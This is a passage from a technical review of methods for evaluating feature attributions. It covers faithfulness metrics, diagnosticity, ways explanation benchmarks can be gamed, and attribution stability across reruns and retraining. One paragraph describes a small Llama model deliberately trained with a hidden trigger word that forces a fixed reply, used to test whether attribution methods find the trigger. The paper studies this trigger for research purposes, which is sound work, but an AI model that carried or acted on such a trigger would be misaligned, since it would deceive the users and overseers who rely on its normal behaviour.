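| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
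| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

All the methods do well on the weighted sum and differ only on the harder networks. KernelSHAP does much worse than Shapley sampling on cancellation and OR. Too few samples is a more likely cause than KernelSHAP's linear approximation, the explanation Lee and colleagues give, because both methods estimate Shapley values and KernelSHAP converges to them with enough samples.

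Some of the other errors come from the order in which the answer key removes inputs. Suppose a feature x has the value 2, and its weight is 3 when the switch is on and 1 when it is off. With the switch on, the output is 6. The key removes x first, which lowers the output to 0, so x gets 6 and the switch gets nothing. Removing the switch first would lower the output to 2, so the switch would get 4 and x would get 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving x 4 and the switch 2, which is marked as an error against the key. Nothing in the network favours either order, and for the cancellation network the key uses the opposite one, removing the yes-or-no feature first.

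The answer key for the meaningful-zero network has a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues want methods to give a heart rate of zero a non-zero attribution, but their formula removes a feature by setting it to zero. This changes nothing when the feature is already zero, so the key lists an attribution of zero. A method can therefore get a perfect score only by also assigning zero, which is the mistake the test was designed to detect.

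The benchmark is more reliable when every reasonable definition gives the same answer. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should get zero attribution under any rule for dividing credit. DeepLIFT is a method that passes differences from a reference backward through the network. Its default version in Captum, a popular software library, gave these inputs a mean squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum applied to the wrong output, and the error was zero once the step was in the right place.

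Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. On the cancellation data, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on networks trained on the same data. The hand-built network blocks the gradient completely when two features conflict, while trained networks seem to spread the conflict over many units.

The benchmark's language-model test involves a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reply with one fixed token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Removing one token at a time scored 1.00 and integrated gradients 0.04 on a version trained so hard on the trigger that its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 50% to 8%. The scores were 0.08 and −0.01 on a more gently trained version that kept its mathematical ability.

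### Two scores that disagree on time series

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used planted signals to check a perturbation metric. Each artificial series had 150 time steps of random noise, with one pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. In four datasets the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it lasted 60 steps instead of 30. The researchers trained two kinds of network on each dataset and computed attributions with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

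They scored each attribution in two ways. The location score measures how well the highest attributions pick out the planted window. It starts from the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of selected steps that lie inside the window and recall is the share of the window that the selection covers. A random ranking has an expected area of about p, the fraction of the series that the window fills, so they rescaled the area to make random rankings score about zero:

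$$\frac{\mathrm{area} - p}{1 - p}$$

If the window fills 40% of the series, for example, an area of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.5.

The degradation score is computed by replacing time steps with zeros or noise, once starting from the highest attributions and once from the lowest. It is the average gap between the two resulting class probabilities, and a large positive gap is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that each order alone evaluates only the end of the ranking it starts from, so combining them tests both ends.

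The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For one network on waves of different heights, occlusion had location scores of 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1, but its degradation scores when inputs were replaced with zeros were 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

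The problem may lie in the degradation score. Replacing steps one at a time produces series unlike the training data, such as a wave with gaps, and the network may react to the gaps. The comparison between classes is also uneven in the length datasets. Baer and colleagues replaced as many steps as the true window contained, so the average covers 30 replacements for class 0 and 60 for class 1.

But the planted window may also be the wrong standard for judging the attributions. Accuracy above 90% in nearly every case shows that the networks could tell the classes apart, but they may not have used the whole window to do so. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network could detect a raised level from the points where it starts and stops alone.

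The key is especially likely to be wrong for class 0. A network could look for the higher or longer pattern and choose class 0 whenever it doesn't find one. In the length datasets, a 30-step wave counts as short because it stops, and the evidence that it has stopped lies just outside the window. A faithful attribution would then get a low location score for class 0, and the study did find low scores for that class in most datasets.

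This second explanation accounts for the low location scores more convincingly, but it does not show that the degradation score is valid. The experiment cannot settle the matter because nobody knows which rules the trained networks learned. Applying both scores to hand-built pattern detectors would be a better test. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports that deletion rankings can conflict with a mathematical property of the attributions. It does not conclude that the metric has failed, because that too would require independent ground truth.

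The time-series results undermine the common assumption that an attribution with a good perturbation score identifies the feature that distinguishes the classes.

### Pairs with a known winner

Another way to check a metric is to give it two explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and count how often it scores them in the right order. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called this share the metric's diagnosticity. For a metric F and explanations u and v:

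$$D(F) = P\big(F \text{ ranks } u \text{ above } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big)$$

In this early study, u came from an established attribution method and v was a set of random numbers. Chan and colleagues built 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). The averages for four of their six metrics were:

| Metric | BERT | CNN |
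|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Smallest share of top words whose removal changes the predicted class | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric has low figures because it gives only a yes or a no, so most pairs tie, and the definition of diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. A low figure therefore does not mean that the metric usually picks the wrong explanation. Suppose that in 100 pairs, removing the top word changes the class only for the real attribution in 8 pairs and only for the random one in 1. The other 91 pairs tie, so diagnosticity is 8%, even though the metric was right in 8 of the 9 pairs that did not tie.

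The study's main weakness is that it assumes established methods are more faithful than random numbers. This is plausible on average, but it is part of what faithfulness metrics are supposed to test. Distinguishing a real method from random numbers should also be easier than distinguishing two real methods.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this assumption by editing the model. They created two versions of a language model that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they gave one version the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first version. In the main experiments, they made these edits with statements in the prompt and left the model's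 weights unchanged.

The researchers tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks. Only one metric had a diagnosticity above 0.5, the level of a coin flip, in all eight combinations, and only five of its eight scores were significantly above that level. This metric measures how much paraphrasing the model's written reasoning changes its prediction. Another metric replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how the prediction scores change. On the fact-checking task, its diagnosticity was 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other. Ties mattered here too. A yes-or-no version of this metric scored only 0.008 on the model where the graded version scored 0.82.

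Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the edits had worked by testing whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task. Low diagnosticity on analogies may therefore be due to failed edits rather than bad metrics.

These metrics are for explanations written in words, so their results are weak evidence about metrics for feature attributions. But the same design would work for attributions too. A researcher could edit a text classifier so that two versions give the same output because of different words, then test whether comprehensiveness is higher for the attribution that identifies the right word. The researcher would still need to check the edits.

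### How well the metrics agree

Metrics that test different claims can legitimately rank the same methods differently, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the metrics is invalid. But the choice of metric can determine which method ranks first. Chan and colleagues found that, for one sentence from a film review, LIME was the best of four methods by the share of words needed to change the prediction and the worst by sufficiency.

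Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found similar conflicts on tabular data. They first ran a known-answer test on a logistic regression model, where each feature's contribution to the raw score is its value times its coefficient. They shuffled a growing share of these correct attributions between inputs, which should steadily worsen a valid metric's score. The score did worsen for an ablation metric, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the loss of performance, but not for PGI, perhaps partly because PGI tests a different claim that suits the gradient better than contributions.

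Barr and colleagues found little agreement among the metrics' rankings of ordinary attributions across their five datasets. PGI's ranking also depended on how many features they disturbed. In one comparison of versions of integrated gradients with different reference values, one version had the highest PGI when they disturbed up to 11 features, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that.

For images, Domeniconi and colleagues report a more favourable result for one perturbation metric. They placed one of six shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and gave every class the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could predict the label. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy. They then measured how closely each metric's scores followed the similarity between the heatmaps and the true shapes.

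Average Drop, a widely used metric, had the lowest correlation with this similarity. It multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the class probability falls. A heatmap of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. ROAD did much better. It compares the effects of removing the most and least relevant pixels, and fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding pixels.

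ARCC, the researchers' own metric, performed best on the shapes. It is the harmonic mean of three scores: ROAD, how concentrated the heatmap is, and how little the heatmap changes when recomputed on an image masked by it. A harmonic mean is low if any score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of about 0.25 and an ordinary average of 0.63.

ARCC's lead over ROAD is weak evidence that it measures faithfulness better. The dataset includes very small shapes by design, so a metric that gives higher scores to concentrated heatmaps has an advantage whether or not its scores depend on the model. On FunnyBirds, a second artificial dataset, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. The mask may also include pixels the network doesn't use, since a network might tell a triangle from a square by the corners alone.

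### A parallel case: sparse autoencoders

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the metrics used in a related field, sparse autoencoder research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The language model's true features are unknown, so researchers rank autoencoders by indirect metrics, as they do attributions.

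Chanin measured reliability by running each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. One metric, TPP, averaged 0.094 at one setting, and a difference between two single runs was trustworthy only if it was at least 0.083. Another metric, based on simple classifiers, averaged 0.763, and a difference of 0.004 was enough.

To measure validity, he trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and added a perfect one that used the true features directly. One metric, SCR, involves switching off the features most associated with a misleading cue. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones on this metric. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 when the test switched off 10 features but −0.64 when it switched off 500.

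A metric can also correlate with true quality but be of little use for comparisons. Scores on one classifier-based test rose with true quality, but almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 out of 1.

The perfect autoencoder is the most useful idea for testing attribution metrics. When a correct attribution is known, the tester can score it with the metric. If a wrong attribution scores better, the metric is either invalid or tests a different claim from the one in the answer key.

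### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Even a metric that passes such tests may stop being informative once people optimize for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation. They added a detector that recognizes whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed. The system sends intact texts to the original model, assigns full confidence to the predicted class when only the highlighted words remain, and assigns it zero confidence when they are missing.

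Suppose the model gives a film review a 70% probability of being positive, and 40% after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The detector lowers the 40% to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

On a dataset of film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65. The best real method, LIME, scored 0.38 without the trick. The trick did not change classification performance on the original reviews.

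The inflated scores are accurate in a narrow sense, because the altered system's confidence does drop when those words are removed. But it drops because the detector recognizes a damaged text, and on intact reviews the system uses the same words as before. The trick requires control over the model, so it mainly threatens comparisons in which developers submit their own models along with the explanations.

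Using a separate evaluator model does not solve the problem. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which judges the highlighted words with a model trained on randomly masked texts. An explanation can encode the label, for instance by highlighting a period in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, and simple codes were enough to get the best possible scores.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, kept the model fixed and searched directly for the order of removal with the best deletion score, in order to study the metric. Earlier researchers had often judged deletion metrics by whether familiar attribution methods kept the same ranking under different settings. This is circular, because the metric is supposed to evaluate those methods. The best possible order avoids the problem because it depends only on the model, the input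 and the settings of the test.

Finding that order is hard because features interact. Take the model 3·(x₁ OR x₂) + x₃ with every feature equal to 1, so that the score is 4. A greedy search removes whichever feature lowers the score most at each step, so it starts with x₃:

| Order of removal | Successive scores | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (greedy) | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 10 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (best) | 4, 4, 1, 0 | 9 |

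Wang and Wang proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two features and sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. Even their greedy search clearly beat all the existing attribution methods they tested.

They call the resulting order the "principled explanation" for the deletion metric. It shows what the metric rewards, but the search also exploits any strange reaction the model has to missing patches, so the best order may not show what the model relies on in a normal image. Wang and Wang found that removing larger patches greatly reduced this problem but made the explanation coarser.

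*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, a method that explicitly optimizes a faithfulness metric. It trains a second network to produce heatmaps for a fixed image classifier. Each training step keeps a randomly chosen number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with black, a blurred copy or random noise, and adjusts the heatmap network to raise the probability of the original class. This approximates maximizing the area under the insertion curve.

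On 1,000 ImageNet photographs not used to train the heatmap networks, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts each heatmap in a single pass, without trying out changes to the image.

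Møller and colleagues defend the target by arguing that a good ranking should preserve as much of the output as possible for any number of pixels. They prove that the best insertion ranking does this if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. The condition fails for 2·x₁ + 5·(x₂ AND x₃) with all features equal to 1. The best single feature is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no ranking can give both. They accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who uses a single heatmap implicitly assumes it.

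Ra-NEM also led when the researchers varied the replacement between noise, black and blur. This is a useful check because the best ranking can depend on the reference value, as Picard and colleagues showed for linear models. But Ra-NEM was trained with the same three kinds of replacement, so the result does not show that it would lead with a new one. Two other tests depend less on the training target, though their results do not show that the heatmaps are correct. Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed least under small changes to the image, and they changed almost completely when the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights.

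Ra-NEM's high score therefore shows that its top-ranked pixels usually preserve the classifier's output under those replacements, including on new images. This is a good reason to use it to find a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction. Because Ra-NEM learns only an order, the score does not show how much each pixel contributed. It also does not show whether the classifier relies on the same pixels when the photograph is intact. Testing Ra-NEM on a network with a known rule, using a replacement it has not trained on, would give better evidence about that.

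## Stability: what is repeated, what is held fixed and what a change means

Anyone who claims that an attribution is stable has to state what varied and what stayed fixed. An analyst may get the same feature ranking every time they rerun SHAP on one model, but a different ranking after retraining the model on slightly different data.

A change can come from four sources, and it means something different in each case:

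| What varies | What stays fixed | What a change usually reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model, method, settings | The model responds differently at the new input, or the method is noisy |
| Random draws inside the method | Model, input, settings | Error in the method's calculation |
| Training data or random seed, with retraining | Input, method, settings | A different model, often because the data allow several good ones |
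| The analyst's settings, such as the reference value | Model, input | A different question |

A change in an attribution is always error when it comes from random draws inside the method, but it may be correct when the input, model or question has changed, because the right answer may have changed too.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose three runs of a procedure give these attributions for six features:

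| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Compared with run 1, run 2 swaps two features at the bottom and run 3 swaps two near the top. The simplest measure is each feature's standard deviation over the R runs:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\phi_i^{(r)} - \bar\phi_i\big)^2}$$

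It is about 0.012 for B, C, D and F, which is 4% of B's average attribution but half of D's.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings. If feature i has rank rᵢ in one run and r′ᵢ in the other, and there are no ties among the d features, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The Jaccard index compares only the sets T and T′ of the top k features. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

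$$J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

The measures disagree about which run is closer to run 1:

| Measure | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is more stable) | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Spearman correlation (higher is more stable) | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Jaccard index of the top two (higher is more stable) | 1 | 0.33 |

The same reversal occurs with real data. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. They retrained each model 20 times on new splits of the data and compared the mean absolute SHAP values for all 190 pairs of runs. Over the full ranking of 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.917, while two tree ensembles averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. But the tree ensembles had the most stable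 top five, with Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a baseline neural network. (Two top-five lists have an index of 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three.) The tree ensembles barely used most of the features, so the order of those features was noisy. This lowers the Spearman correlation but would matter little to someone who reads only the top of the list.

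### Small changes to the input

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, also defined max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

In the two-feature model x₁ + 3·x₂, the gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is zero. The contributions are (x₁, 3·x₂), so moving x₂ by 0.1 changes them by 0.3, which is their max-sensitivity for r = 0.1. This doesn't make the contributions worse, because the score also changed by 0.3 and unchanged contributions would no longer add up to it.

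Doubling every attribution also doubles its max-sensitivity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that this makes scores hard to compare across methods. Dividing the change by the length of the original attribution helps. For the contributions (4, 3), which have length 5, the relative change is 0.06.

Attributions can also have a large max-sensitivity when they describe the model correctly. For min(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 1.05) and (0, 1) at (1.05, 1). The two inputs are 0.07 apart, but the attributions differ by 1.41. Both attributions are correct because the output depends only on the smaller feature. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs would reduce this difference. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing of this kind can lower infidelity as well as sensitivity.

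Testers can't check every nearby input, so they sample a few. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using 20 slightly altered copies of each input, with changes between 0.01 and 0.05. The largest change in attribution among 20 samples can be smaller than the true maximum but not larger, and because the datasets had 93 features on average, many directions were left untried. If LIME also draws new random variants for each copy, the score includes sampling noise. Rerunning LIME on the unaltered input would show how much.

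### Random draws with the model held fixed

The function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a reference of zero, illustrates sampling error. The exact Shapley values are (½, ½), but each random order gives one feature the whole score. An estimate from n orders therefore has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.16 for 10 orders and 0.016 for 1,000. With 10 orders, about three runs in four would rank one feature above the other, although their Shapley values are equal.

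More computation reduces this error, and some models allow an exact calculation. Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, as exact once the analyst has decided what a missing feature means.

For other models, the error can change which feature ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept each trained model fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times, each with a new random sample of 100 background rows, which supply values for the missing features. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature for a neural network differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

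The Euclidean distances between runs were small throughout. Almost none exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set from randomly generated attributions, but 49% of the top-three comparisons for the same network on Give Me Some Credit exceeded the threshold for that measure. A likely reason is that many features had similar attributions, so small errors were enough to reorder them.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the model's training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small datasets, and background sampling caused more on the large ones. A larger background sample cannot remove disagreement between models, so it is useful to know which source is larger before choosing a remedy.

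### Retraining and two nearly identical features

Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a room from x₁ and x₂, the readings of two thermometers in that room. One training run may produce model A, with weights (1, 0), and another may produce model B, with weights (0, 1). Both predict equally well. At the input (1, 1), with a reference of zero, the contributions equal the weights.

Deleting one feature at a time shows how well each attribution predicts the fall in each model's score. The mean squared errors are:

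| Attribution | Error on model A | Error on model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average, (½, ½) | ¼ | ¼ |

Each model's attribution is perfectly faithful, yet the two attributions have a Spearman correlation of −1 and different top features. A better attribution method could not remove this disagreement, because the models use different thermometers. The disagreement comes from the training data, in which neither thermometer is a better predictor than the other.

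The average describes neither model A nor model B, though it would be exact for a third model that averages the two readings. It is also the single vector with the lowest average error over A and B, so it is a reasonable summary of such models as a group.

Similar swaps occur in medicine. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) retrained a model on resampled data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which tend to rise and fall together, were the two most important predictors in one of the retrained models but ranked at the bottom in some others.

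*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns the example into a theorem about rankings. It calls a ranking faithful if it follows the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it has no ties. Suppose model A gives x₁ the higher attribution and model B gives it to x₂. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁ first for model B too, which is unfaithful to B. So no ranking can have all three properties. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

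The proof is short because stability is defined as a ranking that never changes, and such a ranking cannot reflect differences between models. The theorem is an obstacle for anyone who wants one ranking to describe every model that training might produce, but not for someone who only needs to explain the model in use.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their predictions about the size of the instability are less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another, they derive that the feature chosen first should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of a feature correlated with it at ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but when they counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

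Different kinds of model can disagree in the same way. In the freight study, the top-five lists of different models had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Balfaqih and Arief argue that the disagreement comes from the models and not the explanations, because replacing the top five SHAP features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. The lists are therefore much better than chance, but they may still contain some error, since each averages sampled SHAP values from 20 runs, with 100 shipments explained in each.

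### When the analyst changes the question

The analyst's settings can remove the disagreement between the thermometer models. SHAP needs a score for inputs with missing features, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define it. An interventional value function fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional value function fills them in based on the known ones.

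Suppose both readings average zero. For model A, knowing only that x₂ = 1 gives an interventional score of 0, because the model ignores x₂. It gives a conditional score of 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. The Shapley rule then produces:

| Value function | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The conditional attribution is perfectly stable across the two models, but it does not show which thermometer a model uses. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second thermometer breaks needs the interventional attribution. The conditional attribution shows how informative each reading is about the model's prediction.

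Other settings have similar effects. In the two-feature model, changing the reference value changed the contributions from (4, 3) to (0.5, 3), and both were correct. For integrated gradients, the contributions also depend on the route from the reference to the input. With the model x₁·x₂, a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a straight line gives each feature ½, while a route that raises x₁ first gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. These differences come from the settings rather than from sampling error, and they are not evidence about the data. Repeating the calculation with one setting will not reveal them.

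### Bootstrapping with retraining

The bootstrap introduced earlier resampled the inputs and kept the model fixed. To include variation in the model, the analyst has to retrain it each time:

1. Draw n rows with replacement from the n rows of data. On average about 63% of the original rows appear at least once.
2. Train a new model on the drawn rows, with the same training settings.
3. Compute attributions for the rows that were not drawn, which the new model has not seen.
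4. Add up the absolute attributions for each feature.
5. Repeat, and examine how each feature's total varies.

The spread combines several sources of variation because both the model and the rows it explains change in every run. Explaining one separate set of rows in every run would remove the variation from the choice of rows. Changing only the random seed would show how much variation remains when the data stay the same.

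Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use this procedure to compute one score per feature:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the other totals, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature that every model uses, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 50. If the standard deviation were 5, the feature would score 20.

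The score was tested on 600 artificial observations with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the class. The model was trained with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program.

| | 1,000 bootstrap runs | 10 bootstrap runs | Single SHAP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative features in the top 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Rank of the strongest feature | 1 | 2 | 669 |
| Lowest rank of an informative feature | 85 | 317 | 670 |

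(The paper's text lists four informative features for the single run, but its table includes a fifth at rank 12.) The single model gave the strongest feature no importance, which is a good reason not to trust one fit when features outnumber observations. The case for the formula itself is weaker because the comparison includes no plain average of SHAP values over the same bootstrap runs, so the gain may come entirely from repetition. A single run of LIME also put six informative features in its top seven, so an unlucky SHAP run may exaggerate the difference.

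Xiang and colleagues also argue that ten runs are often enough, because a feature's total should roughly follow a normal distribution, which a mean and a standard deviation describe. Their theorem assumes that different rows' attributions are independent, but all the rows in one run share the same model. With the thermometers, x₁ gets credit on every row if training produces model A and on none if it produces model B. Its total is therefore either large or zero, and adding more rows does not make the distribution normal.

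The formula also penalizes features that have a near-duplicate. Suppose each thermometer has an average attribution of 1 per row in half the runs and 0 in the rest, so that P₀ = ½, m = 1 and s = ½. Each thermometer then scores 1. A third feature with a steady median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 2.5 and ranks above both, although every model relies more on one of the thermometers than on the third feature. This ranking may suit a researcher who wants a short list of dependable predictors, but it is a poor guide to what any one model uses.

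Repetition is still worthwhile, as real data with few observations show. Xiang and colleagues trained models on three different splits of a leukemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements per sample. All three models classified their test samples perfectly, but their top three genes differed. With so many measurements, many sets of genes can separate the two types of leukemia.

For a photograph of a ship, the highest attribution fell on the water in one retrained image model and on the ship in another. The combined map of 50 models highlighted the ship. That map is not a correction of the model that relied on the water, even though it looks more sensible.

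### Estimating the spread without retraining

Retraining a model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, tried to predict which attributions would vary. Their method keeps the structure of a decision tree fixed and calculates how much the attributions could change if a few extra observations with unknown labels landed in its leaves, the end points where the tree stores its predictions. A leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 predicts 0.333. One extra case could lower this to 20/61 = 0.328 or raise it to 21/61 = 0.344. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf predictions, so the method can compute the lowest and highest SHAP value that a given number of extra cases could produce.

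The researchers compared the widths of these intervals with the results of 100 bootstrap retrainings. For each test input, they took the range from the lowest to the highest attribution that each feature received over the retrainings. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the ranges and the interval widths, and averaged it over the inputs. These are the results with two extra cases:

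| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

For random forests, the method is therefore a good guide to which features' attributions vary most. The correlations are lower for single trees, which makes sense because retraining can change which features a tree splits on, and the intervals don't account for this. A forest averages over 100 trees, so a change in one tree matters less.

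A correlation between widths does not show that the intervals are wide enough, because the correlation would be the same if every interval were ten times narrower. Attribution size may also explain part of the agreement, since a large attribution can vary more under both procedures, while an unused feature has an attribution near zero in both. Comparing the bootstrap ranges with the sizes of the original attributions would show how much information the intervals add beyond size.

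### Adding features to an explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the word "stability" for something else. They turn an attribution into a set R of top features, show the model only those features, and note the predicted class. They then add up to r further features and check whether the class stays the same. The stability rate is the probability that it does:

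$$\tau_r = \Pr_{R'}\big[\text{the model predicts the same class for } x_{R'} \text{ and } x_R\big]$$

Here R′ is drawn uniformly from all sets that contain R and at most r other features. In one example, a set of image regions chosen by LIME was enough for a model to recognize a sea turtle, but adding three more regions changed the prediction to "coral reef".

For example, a model might predict "yes" when 3·x₁ − 2·x₂ − 2·x₃ + 2·x₄ is above zero, with every feature equal to 1 and removed features set to zero. The explanation is x₁ alone, which gives a score of 3. There are seven ways to add at most two features, including adding none. Only adding x₂ and x₃ together changes the prediction, by lowering the score to −1. The stability rate is 6/7, or 0.86. An older, stricter notion called hard stability requires the prediction to stay the same after every addition. This explanation satisfies it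 for one added feature but not for two.

Checking every set is impossible for an image with hundreds of regions, so Jin and colleagues draw N sets at random and count how often the prediction survives. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability, this means 150 samples, however many features there are. They also offer a check for hard stability that needs only 22 samples at the same levels. If more than 10% of the additions would change the prediction, the chance that all 22 samples preserve it is below 10%. Some additions may still change the prediction even when the check passes, so it does not prove hard stability in the original sense.

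Unlike the other measures, the stability rate doesn't involve recomputing the attribution. It tests how the model reacts to partly hidden inputs, so it is closer to sufficiency and shares sufficiency's difficulty with unnatural inputs. It also compares each prediction with the prediction for R alone, not for the full input. A set that makes the model predict the wrong class can therefore have a high stability rate, and if a model always predicts the same class, every explanation has a rate of 1.

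Jin and colleagues kept the top quarter of the features in their experiments. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and every method beat a random selection. On short texts, the methods were harder to tell apart.

### From stable to correct

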